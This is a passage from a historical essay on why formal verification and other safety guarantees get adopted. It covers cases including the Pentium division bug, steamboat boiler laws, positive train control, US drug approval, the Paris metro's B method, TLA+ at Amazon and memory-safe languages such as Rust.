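Edsger Dijkstra had already attacked an earlier version of the paper as "a political pamphlet from the Middle Ages". Leslie Lamport, another pioneer of reasoning about programs, replied to the paper that a theorem either follows from its axioms or doesn't, and that a general election can't decide which. Both sides had a point, because Lamport was describing what makes a proof valid, while De Millo and his co-authors were describing how people come to know that it is.

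Machine checking has since resolved part of the objection. Hardly anyone will read the 200,000 lines of the seL4 proof, but a theorem prover checks every step, and many other people use and examine the same prover. Readers need to trust the prover and understand the statement it checked. The point about informal requirements still holds, and so does a social version of the objection. Fifteen of the 29 practitioners in the 2025 interviews found it hard to communicate with people outside their field. One said they could either ask colleagues to trust them or lay out all the issues.

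In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer reopened the argument in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*. He wrote that a proof concerns an abstract object, while a running program is a physical process, so no proof can guarantee how a machine will behave. Many computer scientists responded angrily, partly because they had never claimed that a proof could. But a commercial dispute was already developing over a similar claim.

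Researchers at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a British defence laboratory, designed a microprocessor called VIPER for safety-critical uses. Its promoters presented it as a commercial chip that had been proven to meet its formal specification. Avra Cohn of the University of Cambridge, who did much of the proof work, had shown that a high-level description of the processor agreed with a more detailed one, and had partly extended the proof to a level closer to the circuits. In a 1989 paper she warned against reading more into these results. She explained that a proof can relate one description of a chip to another, but can't cover the physical device or the designer's intentions, because neither is a description that logic can work on. Reviewers working for NASA also concluded that the proof was incomplete.

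Charter Technologies, a small company that had licensed VIPER, sued the Ministry of Defence in 1991, alleging that the ministry had misrepresented how far the design had been proved. The company went into liquidation before the case came to trial, so no court ruled on what a seller may call a proof. There is little evidence on whether the dispute deterred other buyers, but it shows that a buyer can take "proved" to mean much more than the people who did the proof would claim.

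### What a successful demonstration changed

If engineers avoided formal verification mainly because they doubted that proof works on real systems, a convincing demonstration should change their minds. The American defence research agency DARPA provided one with its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which ran from 2012 to about 2017. At the start, a team of professional hackers easily took control of a small commercial quadcopter. Researchers then rebuilt its software with verified components and gave the hackers the source code, but the hackers failed to break in.

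The programme went on to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Engineers used seL4 to separate the critical parts of its software from the rest, so that an attacker who took over one part could not reach the others. Verifying all of the software would have been far too expensive. In 2015 the hackers received access to one part of the helicopter's computer system, but they could not get any further in the six weeks they were given.

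This was a strong test by most standards, because the aircraft was real, the attackers were skilled, and staff at a large manufacturer had taken part in the work. Most of the old software could also stay as it was, which suggested a way around the cost problem.

General adoption did not follow. In 2021 Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, disbanded the group that had created seL4, although its members carried on elsewhere and the kernel gained some commercial users. In 2023 DARPA launched another programme, PROVERS, to make formal tools usable by ordinary software developers. In 2025 Brugger and colleagues listed seL4 among the projects that had shown verification was useful and applicable at scale, but described its industrial use as limited. That was 16 years after the seL4 proof, about twice as long as the technologies in Redwine and Riddle's study typically took to go from finished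 product to widespread use.

HACMS suggests that seeing formal verification work is not enough to make engineers adopt it, though it is a single case and military contractors may use its methods without saying so. The demonstration showed that the method could protect a real aircraft, but other companies still needed trained engineers, specifications and customers with a reason to pay. DARPA had paid for the work on the helicopter, while a manufacturer of civilian drones would have had to fund it itself.

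### Would customers choose a verified product?

Customers could supply that money if they preferred verified products and could recognise them. In *Are Users More Willing to Use Formally Verified Password Managers?*, Carreira, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) surveyed 200 ordinary users online, with an average age of 26, about what would make them more willing to use a password manager, a program that generates and stores passwords.

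| Feature | Share more willing to use the product |
|---|---|
| Easy for beginners | 87% |
| "Mathematically correct" | 86.5% |
| From a trustworthy, familiar company | 81.5% |
| Free | 78% |
| Certified by the "Password Manager Security Group" | 76.5% |
| Has tutorials and other support | 73.5% |
| Inexpensive | 69% |

Survey participants rated proof very highly, but they rated every other feature very highly too, and most of the differences between features were not statistically significant. Participants could approve of every feature without giving anything up. The survey did not test whether they would choose a verified product over a cheaper one with more functions, a choice real buyers might face.

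The wording also made proof sound stronger than it usually is. To avoid jargon, the researchers said the features of a mathematically correct password manager were as trustworthy as a mathematical proof, and did not mention assumptions or unverified parts. People can miss such limits. In the researchers' earlier interviews, ten participants tried an unverified prototype that marked certain features with a green icon for formal verification, and three of them concluded that the whole program was verified.

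Carreira and colleagues invented a "Password Manager Security Group" to test whether survey respondents would approve of anything that sounded good, and about three-quarters approved of it. If customers make purchases the way these respondents answered, a company could get most of the commercial benefit of a proof by putting an impressive name on its product instead.

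## What changed when a costly failure came first?

Most companies did not adopt formal verification after a demonstration showed that it could protect a real helicopter. Chip-makers did adopt it in the years after Intel sold a processor that sometimes divided incorrectly. American boilers, railways and medicines also came under stricter safety rules after serious failures. In all four cases the technique existed before the failure, and people had often been arguing for it for years. The order of events doesn't prove that the failure caused the change, because adoption may already have been under way, and the measure adopted might not have prevented the failure.

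### The Pentium division bug

Inmos used formal methods to build a floating-point unit in the 1980s. By 1994 academic researchers, the main advocates of formal verification, had since developed tools that could automatically check some circuits for every possible input. But most chip-makers still relied on simulation, in which engineers run a software model of the chip on chosen inputs before manufacturing it.

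Intel's Pentium, released in 1993, divided numbers by a faster method than its predecessor used, similar to long division in base four. At each step, the chip used the leading digits of the remainder and the divisor to look up the next digit of the answer in a table. The digits ran from −2 to 2, so a negative digit could correct an earlier one that was slightly too large. Five of the table's 2,048 cells contained 0 instead of 2, an error too large for later digits to correct.

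The chip reached those cells in only about one in 9 billion random divisions, and the answer was usually still right to eight or nine digits. *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (Pratt, 2005) reports that the engineer Tim Coe found one of the worst errors, in which dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 gave an answer that was wrong by about one part in 16,000. Pratt also explains that testers could easily miss the fault because engineers who believe the chip never uses a cell have no reason to test it.

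Intel blamed a script that had failed to copy five entries into a table on the chip. *Intel's $475 million error* disputes this, based on a reconstruction of the table from microscope images of the circuit. It found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless, in a pattern that matches a mathematical mistake about where one region of the table should end. Intel fixed the table by filling all the unused cells with 2, which made its circuitry about a third smaller, so the correct design would have been cheaper than the faulty one.

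Intel's testers found the Pentium bug in May 1994, and the company quietly corrected later chips. In October the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed wrong results in his research on prime numbers and told others. Intel at first offered replacements only to customers who could show they needed the accuracy, which infuriated the rest. On 12 December IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers, and about a week later Intel agreed to replace every faulty chip, at a cost of $475 million.

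The harm to users was probably much smaller. Intel estimated that a typical user would meet the error once in 27,000 years, while IBM, which had a competing processor, estimated once every few days. *Intel's $475 million error* mostly agrees with Intel, and identifies only Nicely as having noticed the bug in actual use. There was almost no externality, because the company that could have prevented the failure paid for it, and probably paid more than the damage was worth.

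Intel's managers responded with the instruction "don't ever let this happen again", according to *Formally Verifying Processor Security* (McLellan, 2019), a blog post for a company that sells verification software. Engineers began proving properties of the floating-point unit in 1996. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) describes the first concerted effort, on the Pentium Pro, as essentially a one-off research project. With the Pentium 4, released in 2000, verification of arithmetic moved into the organisation that developed the product. In *Intel's Successes with Formal Methods*, the Intel engineer Harrison (2003) reported that formal verification was standard practice for the company's floating-point arithmetic and had covered about 20% of the Pentium 4 design.

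AMD moved at least as fast as its competitor Intel, although the failure was Intel's. In 1995 J Moore, Matt Kaufmann and AMD's Thomas Lynch used the theorem prover ACL2 to show that the division program of AMD's forthcoming K5 processor was correct. AMD later used ACL2 to verify floating-point circuits in its Athlon processor.

Intel went further with the Core i7, launched in 2008, using formal verification in place of most simulation for the execution cluster, the part of the processor that does the calculations. The engineers used symbolic simulation, which feeds a circuit variables instead of specific ones and zeros, so that a single run covers many inputs. Ordinary simulation could check only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Two 80-bit numbers have 2¹⁶⁰ possible combinations, and Intel's simulations of the full chip ran at two or three cycles a second, compared with 2.66 billion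 on the finished processor. All the simulation that a large server farm could do before manufacture amounted to a few minutes of real operation.

The work took about 20 person-years and covered more than 2,700 basic operations. The team was about the size of a normal testing team, or slightly larger. Three bugs in the cluster still reached the manufactured chip, the fewest for any cluster in the design. Full-chip testing caught two more that the proofs had missed. Three of these five bugs came from a wrong specification, and the other two were in parts the team had not finished verifying.

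Kaivola and colleagues also give a reason why formal verification spread slowly even at Intel, where doing without it had been so costly. When engineers add proof to thorough simulation, the simulation finds most of the bugs and gets most of the credit. The few that remain are in obscure corners and take a great deal of work to find, so proof looks like a poor investment. Managers could set the full cost of proof against the cost of the testing it made unnecessary only when proof replaced simulation. Intel took 14 years to make that replacement, and depended on tools, reusable code and experience from several earlier processors.

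The bug clearly mattered to Intel's decision. Two Intel engineers, Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021), date the company's focus on verifying arithmetic to 1994. But the technique was also maturing. Within about two years of the bug, several academic groups had published ways to verify dividers of the Pentium's type. Intel would probably have had better tools by the late 1990s anyway, and the bug gave it a reason to pay to use them.

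The remedy suited the failure, because a proof that the table met the mathematical requirements would have exposed the missing entries. The next major failure came in 2018, when researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, weaknesses that let one program infer another's secrets from side effects of how a processor works. Intel's proofs had not ruled these out, because they were about whether the chip calculated the right answers, and a chip can do that while leaking data. Bar Kama and Kaivola later adapted symbolic simulation to look for leaks, and found potential ones that nobody had known about.

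Formal verification is now common in chip design, but far from universal. In an industry survey cited in a Semiconductor Engineering article by a supplier of formal verification services, more than a third of projects to design application-specific chips used formal property checking, as did about half of those with more than 10 million logic gates. The share was almost a quarter for chips that engineers can reprogram after manufacture, where a bug is usually cheaper to fix.

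### Steam boilers

Engineers knew how to make boilers safer long before American law required it. A safety valve lets steam escape above a set pressure. In a hydrostatic test, an inspector fills the boiler with cold water and raises the pressure above the boiler's normal working level. A weak boiler leaks or splits instead of exploding, because compressed water stores far less energy than steam. France required such tests for high-pressure boilers in the 1820s.

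In 1824, after an explosion on the steamboat *Aetna* killed 13 people in New York harbour, the House of Representatives discussed a ban on high-pressure steamboat engines. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* recounts that the proposal lapsed, partly because members had almost no information about boilers. In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis and killed about 60 people. The Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, to investigate. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, describe its experiments, which included blowing up boilers in a quarry. The researchers disproved a popular theory that water in an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen then exploded. But the institute printed only 500 separate copies of the report, and few people who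 ran steamboats knew of it.

In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing about 150 people, and Congress passed its first steamboat safety law that July. The law required boiler inspections twice a year but set no criteria for them. Inspectors lived on the $5 fee that owners paid for each inspection, so many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent.

Congress tried again in 1852. In the eight months before the new law, seven boiler explosions on steamboats killed more than 700 people, according to *Steamboat Act of 1852*. The law came 33 days after the *Henry Clay* was lost on the Hudson with at least 70 lives, according to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026). It limited working pressure to 110 pounds per square inch and required a yearly hydrostatic test at one and a half times the working pressure. It also required engineers to hold licences and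 one safety valve to be kept in a locked case so that crews could not tamper with it, and it made inspectors federal employees.

Langlois and colleagues combined records of explosions on the western rivers with estimates of how far passengers and crew travelled. Averages of their yearly rates show how safety changed around the two laws:

| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles |
|---|---|
| 1825–28 | 52 |
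| 1829–33 | 32 |
| 1834–38 | 23 |
| 1839–43 | 10 |
| 1844–48 | 10 |
| 1849–52 | 7.5 |
| 1853–56 | 2.6 |
| 1857–60 | 2.0 |

The rate had fallen by about 85% before the 1852 law took effect. Boilermakers and crews had made many small improvements, including the "doctor pump", which fed water to the boilers independently of the main shaft and came into wide use in the years before 1852. Earlier pumps ran off the main shaft and stopped when the boat did. Because steamboats kept their fires burning at the dock, the water level dropped and the exposed metal overheated, which was a common cause of explosions.

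The rate also halved after the 1838 law, but Langlois and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of that law once they allowed for the general trend. Since the inspections were so weak, the trend is the likelier explanation. The effect of the 1852 law was large and statistically significant. Their projections imply about 130 explosions from 1853 to 1860 if the earlier trend had continued, but 47 occurred. Some of that difference may be due to the new pumps, which arrived around the same time as the law. Still, unlike the 1838 law, the 1852 law required a test that could find weak boilers.

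Enforcement was still uneven. The *Sultana* was badly overloaded and had a poorly repaired boiler when it exploded near Memphis in 1865, killing more than 1,700 people. Congress put inspection under a central authority in 1871.

These laws covered boilers on vessels but not in factories. In 1866, businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, some of whom had discussed the idea since 1857, founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. It regularly inspected the boilers it insured and could refuse to cover any its inspectors thought unsafe. Because the company would have to pay for an explosion, it had a direct financial reason to inspect properly, which the inspectors of 1838 had lacked. But owners could avoid inspection by not buying insurance, and around 1900 several hundred boilers still exploded in the United States each year.

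On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The building collapsed and burned, and 58 people died. Investigators traced the explosion to a crack in a lap seam, where the overlapping edges of the boiler plate were riveted together. The overlap leaves the shell slightly out of round, so changes in pressure bend the metal at the seam. A crack can then grow between the plates, where an inspector cannot see it. Engineers already knew a better design, the butt joint, in which the edges meet and separate straps cover them.

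Massachusetts set up a Board of Boiler Rules in 1907, and Ohio followed with its own rules in 1911. Manufacturers who sold across the country now faced the prospect of different rules in every state. In 1911 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) also appointed a committee to write a uniform code, and issued the first edition, dated 1914, in 1915. The code required butt joints along the length of any boiler shell more than 36 inches across. This requirement addressed the Brockton failure better than more frequent inspection would have, because it removed a defect that inspectors could easily miss.

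The society had no power to impose its code, so states made it compulsory one at a time over the following decades. Effective American law followed the French rules by about 30 years for passenger steamboats and by nearly a century for factory boilers.

### Positive train control

Positive train control stops a train when its driver fails to. A computer on the locomotive tracks the train's position and receives signals, speed limits and switch settings by radio. It continually calculates the train's stopping distance. If the driver does not slow down in time, the computer gives a warning and then applies the brakes.

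In 1922 federal regulators ordered 49 railroads to install simpler equipment on part of their networks that could stop a train automatically. In the late 1980s the Burlington Northern railroad tested a system based on satellite positioning in Minnesota, but never extended it to the rest of its lines. Amtrak began using a modern system on parts of its route between Washington and Boston in 2000. Railroads had therefore started adopting the technology before the law required it, but slowly. The Mercatus Center's *Positive Train Control* quotes the Federal Railroad Administration, the safety regulator, which blamed "prohibitive capital costs" for the slow pace.

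The best-known advocate was the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator. In testimony to Congress, the NTSB (2019) traced the issue to August 1969, when two commuter trains collided head-on at Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. By its count, the technology would have prevented more than 150 later accidents, which killed almost 300 people.

The NTSB exaggerates when it claims to have urged positive train control for 50 years. Railway Age's *PTC's 50th Anniversary* quotes the original 1970 recommendation, which asked the regulator only to "study the feasibility" of automatic control where passenger trains must meet other trains. Even that depended on Congress giving the regulator more authority. The board's later recommendations were much stronger. After a 1996 collision near Silver Spring, Maryland, for example, it called on the railroad CSX to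 install such a system.

On 12 September 2008, a commuter train in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The commuter train's driver had been texting. Thirty-four days later, the president signed a law requiring positive train control by the end of 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or the most dangerous toxic gases. The economist Ellig, of the Mercatus Center, found that the congressional hearings and committee reports contained no analysis of the problem's causes, the alternatives, or the costs and benefits of what he called a $12.5 billion mandate.

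The Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2012) acknowledges that the regulator had supported the technology for years but had repeatedly voiced reservations about an immediate mandate. When it wrote the detailed rule in 2010, it put the costs over 20 years at $9.5 billion to $13.2 billion, depending on how heavily it discounted future years. It put the safety benefits at only $440 million to $674 million, so the costs were about 20 times the benefits. The regulator issued the rule anyway because Congress had already imposed the requirement.

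The accident record suggests that pessimistic accounting alone does not explain this ratio. Almost 300 deaths in 50 years is about six a year. Even at $10 million per life, preventing them all would be worth $60 million a year, or $1.2 billion over 20 years before discounting. Preventing injuries and property damage would add to that figure, but those benefits would have to be several times the value of the lives to cover the cost.

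Both sides of the industry commissioned studies that supported their own interests. The railroads' study found no substantial business benefits and included a warning that the expense could crowd out other safety technology (Progressive Railroading, 2010). A month later the Chlorine Institute, whose members feared that railroads would pass the cost on to them, submitted a study concluding that the regulator had vastly understated the benefits. The regulator's figures left out possible gains from running trains more efficiently. A large release of chlorine in a city would also cost far more than any accident in the board's count, though nobody had good evidence of how likely one was.

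Railroads missed the 2015 deadline by a wide margin. Congress extended it to the end of 2018 and gave many of them until the end of 2020, when they finished equipping the required lines. That was 12 years after Chatsworth and about three decades after the Minnesota tests. The technology was very well suited to preventing a crash like Chatsworth, because one of its main purposes is to stop a train that has passed a red signal. It does little to protect people who drive onto level crossings or walk on the tracks, who account for most deaths on American railways each year.

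### Drug approval

In 1937 an American company could sell a new medicine without checking whether it was poisonous. Animal testing of drugs was already established. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had been seeking a stronger law since 1933, but its bill had stalled in Congress. That autumn the S. E. Massengill Company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early drug against bacterial infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison, and the company had checked the flavour and appearance but not the toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children.

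The FDA could seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. In June 1938, less than a year after the deaths, a new law required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. This requirement suited the failure well, since a simple animal test would have revealed the poison. Congress passed the law quickly because it had already been debating a bill for five years.

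The next major change followed thalidomide, a sedative first sold in West Germany in 1957. Many babies whose mothers took it during pregnancy were born with severely malformed limbs, and the drug affected about 10,000 children worldwide. Few of them were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, had used the 1938 law to withhold approval until she had better evidence of safety. But the company that hoped to sell it had already supplied it to more than a thousand American doctors for supposed trials, and many patients did not know the drug was experimental.

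Congress tightened the law in October 1962. In most cases, companies now had to get patients' consent to trials, and a drug could no longer go on sale simply because the FDA had not objected in time. Both changes addressed weaknesses that thalidomide had exposed. The law also required companies to show, through well-controlled studies, that a new drug worked. Medical researchers had shown how to run such studies by 1948, when a British trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis assigned patients to treatment at random.

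The effectiveness requirement came from a different argument, Senator Estes Kefauver's objection to patients paying for medicines that did nothing. He had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over its prices. His bill was in trouble until news about thalidomide revived it. Congress dropped his main proposals to lower prices but kept the requirement to prove effectiveness. That requirement would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because the drug was an effective sedative.

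## When have guarantees been adopted without a disaster?

Intel, the American railways, and the makers of boilers and medicines all changed after something went badly wrong. Other organisations have paid for stronger evidence of safety without a disaster to prompt them. The Paris transport operator wanted to run more trains on a crowded line. Amazon's systems were so busy that a one-in-a-billion event could happen every quarter of an hour. Google could count how many of its security holes came from one kind of programming error. In the late 1990s, companies knew the exact day their software might fail.

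### Railway signalling in Paris

In 1977 the RATP, the public company that runs the Paris metro, began work with its suppliers on SACEM, a computer system to supervise train speeds on Line A of the city's express network. Dehbonei and Mejia (1994), in *Formal development of software in railways safety critical systems*, explain that it was meant to cut the interval between trains from 2.5 minutes to 2. That would allow 30 trains an hour instead of 24 on the same tracks.

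Signalling engineers knew how to build safe equipment from electromechanical relays, which fall back to a safe state when they fail. They had no equivalent procedure for software, and SACEM was the first French signalling system to depend heavily on software for safety. Its developers therefore proved the code correct using a method developed by Tony Hoare, in which an engineer writes down what must be true before and after each piece of a program, then proves that if the first condition holds, the second will hold after the code runs.

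Such a proof is only as good as the "after" statements, so the certification authorities asked for a check on those too. The computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial helped the engineers write a formal specification of the finished program, and they used it to derive better statements. *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2017) reports that this work uncovered about 20 unsafe scenarios, which the team corrected before SACEM entered service in 1989.

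Proving a program after writing it was expensive. Woodcock and colleagues put the validation of the whole system at about 100 person-years, for 21,000 lines of code, 63% of them critical to safety. (The RATP's own count is more than 60,000 lines.) For later projects, the RATP and its suppliers turned to Abrial's B method, in which engineers start from the specification and work down to the code in small steps, proving each step as they go. This process is called refinement:

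1. Engineers write the safety requirement as an invariant, a condition that must always hold. In Dehbonei and Mejia's example, if the train is going faster than the allowed speed, the emergency brake is on.
2. They describe each operation only by its effect, and prove that it preserves the invariant. An operation that recorded a new speed but ignored the brake would fail, because the new speed might be over the limit.
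3. They replace mathematical objects with ones a computer can store, such as a set with a list, and settle details left open earlier, such as which of two actions comes first. They prove that each new version still does what the previous one promised.
4. A translation program turns the last version, which is already close to code, into an ordinary programming language such as Ada.

Line 14 of the metro, which opened without drivers in October 1998, was the first large test. Its safety-critical software had 86,000 lines of Ada and required 27,800 proofs. A computer completed most of them unaided, and people spent 7.1 person-months helping with the other 8.1%, or about 2,250. The seL4 microkernel has a tenth as much code, but its proof took 11 person-years, not counting work on the reusable tools.

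The comparison understates the work on Line 14, because the 7.1 months exclude the time spent writing 115,000 lines of B. The software was also easier to prove. Each part runs through the same short cycle every 350 milliseconds without interruption, and B's rules exclude several programming features that make proofs difficult. Engineers used B only for the safety-critical third of the software. For that third, they skipped unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately, and relied on proofs and tests of the larger system.

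The RATP was an unusually capable buyer. It helped turn B into an industrial tool, Atelier B, which CLEARSY sells. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* acknowledges that the tool would not exist without the RATP. The RATP also asked for formal methods in its calls for tender and employed people who could judge the results. Since 2010, its assessors have translated suppliers' software into mathematical models and proved safety properties themselves, whatever checks the supplier has done. A supplier that does careful work can therefore expect the RATP to notice, whereas Akerlof's car sellers could not expect this of their buyers. The RATP also cared whether the software was safe because it would be running the trains.

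The RATP used model checking instead of B for interlocking, the equipment that prevents signallers from setting conflicting routes. It had tried B but found the notation too unfamiliar to signalling engineers, and no supplier was building computerised interlockings with B.

EN 50128, the European standard for railway software, highly recommends formal methods at its two most demanding safety levels, according to Ter Beek and colleagues. A supplier can use other techniques but has to justify the choice. The first edition appeared in 2001, three years after Line 14 opened, so it was not the reason Paris adopted formal methods, but it gave other buyers a reason to ask for them.

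Siemens, which took over the Line 14 supplier's business, later used B for all its safety-critical train-control software, including on New York's Canarsie Line. *B in Large-Scale Projects*, written by Siemens engineers, reports that B costs no more than conventional development, and less once validation is included. Outsiders cannot check that claim without the company's accounts, but a manufacturer would be unlikely to keep using an expensive method on every project if its customers would accept a cheaper one.

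### TLA+ at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, did not need any authority's approval before selling its software. An engineer, Chris Newcombe, took the initiative because he was unhappy with the bugs that remained in systems he had designed, even though Amazon considered those systems successful. *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) describes how he found a remedy.

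At first Newcombe did not consider formal methods, because of the widespread view that they suited only tiny problems. He changed his mind after reading a paper by Pamela Zave, who had used the modelling language Alloy to find serious faults in Chord, a prize-winning design for sharing data across many computers. Alloy proved too limited for Amazon's designs, but he then came across TLA+, a specification language by Leslie Lamport, in the appendix to a paper on a related problem. In 2011 he tried to interest his colleagues in TLA+, but they had almost no spare time.

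One of them, Tim Rath, had designed the part of the DynamoDB database that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. He had tested it with simulated network failures and written informal proofs, which exposed several bugs. He soon made time for TLA+, and in a couple of weeks he learned it and described the design as a set of possible states and the steps between them, including crashes and recoveries. A model checker then explored the steps in every order and found a sequence that could lose customers' data.

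The shortest sequence that led to the loss had 35 steps. Even with only two possible next steps at each point, there would be 2³⁵, or about 34 billion, sequences of that length, which helps explain why reviewers and testers missed this one.

Such a sequence might never occur in a small system, but by 2013 Amazon's storage service S3 regularly handled 1.1 million requests a second. At that rate, an event that affects one request in a billion would happen about every 15 minutes. Newcombe and his colleagues report that AWS had often seen combinations of events at least as complicated as the one Rath found. Amazon's engineers therefore had good reason to expect this one. If a bug destroyed customers' data, fixing it later would not bring the data back.

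Newcombe could now show other teams Rath's success. He called his presentation "Debugging Designs" and described TLA+ as "exhaustively testable pseudo-code" (pseudo-code is the informal outline programmers often write before the real program). At first he avoided the words "formal", "verification" and "proof" because engineers associated them with impractical methods.

A team working on S3 asked for help immediately afterwards, and model checking found two bugs in its new network algorithm. Another engineer tried TLA+ on a bug that had surfaced only after months of testing, and the model checker found it in seconds. It also showed that the fix, which the team had reviewed, did not work. By 2014 seven teams were using TLA+, and managers were setting aside time for it in their annual plans.

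Newcombe and his colleagues list ten bugs in five components of AWS systems. In a sixth component, model checking missed a bug because the engineers had checked that nothing bad could happen but not that the system would eventually finish its work. They also acknowledge that they did not know whether the final code matched the verified design. TLA+ did not help with overloads, in which slow responses lead customers' computers to repeat their requests and slow the system further.

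These are Amazon's own reports, and they do not compare teams that used TLA+ with similar teams that did not. The bugs are better evidence than the general praise, because each comes with a sequence of steps that other engineers could follow. TLA+ also made the systems faster, because engineers could test in the specification whether a risky shortcut was safe. This gave them an immediate, measurable benefit, which preventing bugs seldom does.

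TLA+ continued to spread, but more slowly than the first results had suggested. *TLA+ at AWS*, the TLA+ Conference's summary of a 2023 talk, reports more than 100 models created inside Amazon. Newcombe and his colleagues had reported in 2014 that engineers at every level could get useful results within two or three weeks, but in 2025 Brooker and Desai wrote in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* that many engineers had struggled with TLA+ once it went beyond the first teams. Most of the early users had volunteered, and some had learned it in their evenings and weekends, so they were probably keener than the average engineer.

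Amazon responded by making the method easier to use. Since 2019 it has developed P, a language in which engineers describe a system as components that send messages to each other, much as they already think of their programs. The S3 team used P to check a major redesign and found several design errors early. In 2023 Amazon added a tool that compares records of what a running system did with what its P specification allows. This addresses part of the old question of whether the code matches the design, but the tool checks only behaviour that occurred.

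Amazon fully proves the correctness of only a few components, such as the software that separates one customer's programs from another's. Proof has also helped engineers make software faster. They sped up a common encryption method by up to 94% on one type of Amazon processor and proved that the changes were correct.

As of 2026, Amazon sells similar techniques to its customers, mainly for checking the output of AI systems. Byron Cook, who founded Amazon's automated reasoning group, told the blog of the company's chief technology officer that one such product can verify accuracy "by up to 99%" (All Things Distributed, *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI*, 2026). A proof either holds or does not, so the percentage must also reflect other steps, presumably including the translation of ordinary sentences into logic. Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming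 language* reports that Amazon is investing in the theorem prover Lean for the same market. Yet the introduction to Software Engineering Daily's 2026 interview with Cook described formal methods as confined until then to a small community of specialists.

### Memory-safe programming languages

A memory error occurs when a program reads or writes computer memory it should not be using. Suppose a program reserves space for a name of 16 characters and then copies in one of 20. The last four characters overwrite whatever is stored next. If that is the address of the next instruction, an attacker who chooses those characters carefully can take control of the computer. In another common memory error, the program keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it for other uses.

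C and C++ leave it to programmers to avoid unsafe memory accesses. A memory-safe language prevents them, either by checking each access while the program runs or by rejecting programs that might make an unsafe one. This guarantee is narrow and does not cover whether the program is otherwise correct, but programmers get it without writing a specification or a proof.

In his 1980 Turing Award lecture, Tony Hoare described a system his company built in the 1960s that checked every access to a list of data. When the company offered to switch off the checks to make programs faster, its customers unanimously refused, because they knew how often the checks caught mistakes. Hoare was horrified that language designers still had not learned this lesson by 1980, and said that leaving out such a precaution would long have been illegal in any respectable branch of engineering.

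The industry had plenty of warnings after that. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself between computers, used a memory error to get into some of the roughly 6,000 machines it infected. In 2014 a memory error called Heartbleed let attackers read passwords and other secrets from a large share of secure websites. Companies fixed each fault but kept writing software in C and C++.

Operating system developers had some excuse for adopting memory safety late. Java, released in 1995, made memory safety common in business software, but Java programs need a "garbage collector", a component that finds and recycles unused memory while the program runs. Garbage collection takes time and can cause pauses, which makes Java a poor choice for the core of an operating system. Rust, which reached its first stable version in 2015, removed most of that overhead. Its compiler, the tool that turns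 source code into a runnable program, tracks which part of the program is responsible for each piece of memory and rejects code that might use the memory after it has been released. The adoption lag for operating systems should therefore be measured from a date much closer to 2015 than to 1980.

Companies had also begun to count how many of their vulnerabilities came from memory errors. In 2019 Matt Miller, a security engineer at Microsoft, reported that these errors accounted for about 70% of the vulnerabilities the company fixed each year. In 2020 Google found almost the same share among 912 serious security bugs in its Chrome browser. These percentages apply to large products written mostly in C and C++, not to all software. But they showed managers that vulnerabilities that had looked like separate accidents were a recurring expense with one main cause.

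Google began supporting Rust in Android, its phone operating system, in 2021. It reports that memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019, 35% in 2022, 24% in 2024 and less than 20% in 2025. The number of these vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the share did not shrink simply because other bugs increased.

This happened even though most of the old C and C++ code stayed in place. Google attributes it to vulnerabilities being concentrated in new code, because people gradually find and fix the ones in old code. It estimated that five-year-old code has between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. If the decline is steady, that is a fall of between a fifth and a third every year. A company that writes its new code in a safe language can leave most of the old code alone and still have fewer vulnerabilities over time. This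 is feasible for many companies that could not afford to rewrite an entire operating system.

In 2025 Google estimated that Android's Rust code had one memory-safety vulnerability per five million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million lines in its C and C++ code. Rust almost certainly explains most of such a large gap, but the exact ratio is unreliable because it is based on a single Rust vulnerability, which Google caught before release, and because researchers have had far longer to search the older code. Google also reported more immediate benefits. Its engineers had to withdraw Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes, and they spent less time reviewing them.

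Governments began recommending memory-safe languages after the first companies had started using them. The American National Security Agency did so in November 2022 and the White House in February 2024. The White House report made much the same case for these languages as for formal methods, which it described, in a passage quoted by Bernardi and colleagues, as a way "to eliminate, not just mitigate, entire bug classes". Later that year, American security agencies asked makers of software for critical infrastructure to publish, by the start of 2026, a plan for dealing with memory errors. None of this was compulsory. It may have persuaded slower companies, but it came too late to explain Google's decision.

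By 2026 Rust was an established choice for new low-level software. In December 2025 the maintainers of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, had agreed that Rust was no longer experimental there. The main obstacle was the enormous amount of C and C++ already in service, and AI systems were starting to reduce the work of translating it. In February 2026 the developers of the Ladybird web browser announced that they had used AI coding tools to translate part of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. They produced about 25,000 lines in two weeks, which the lead developer thought would have taken him months by hand.

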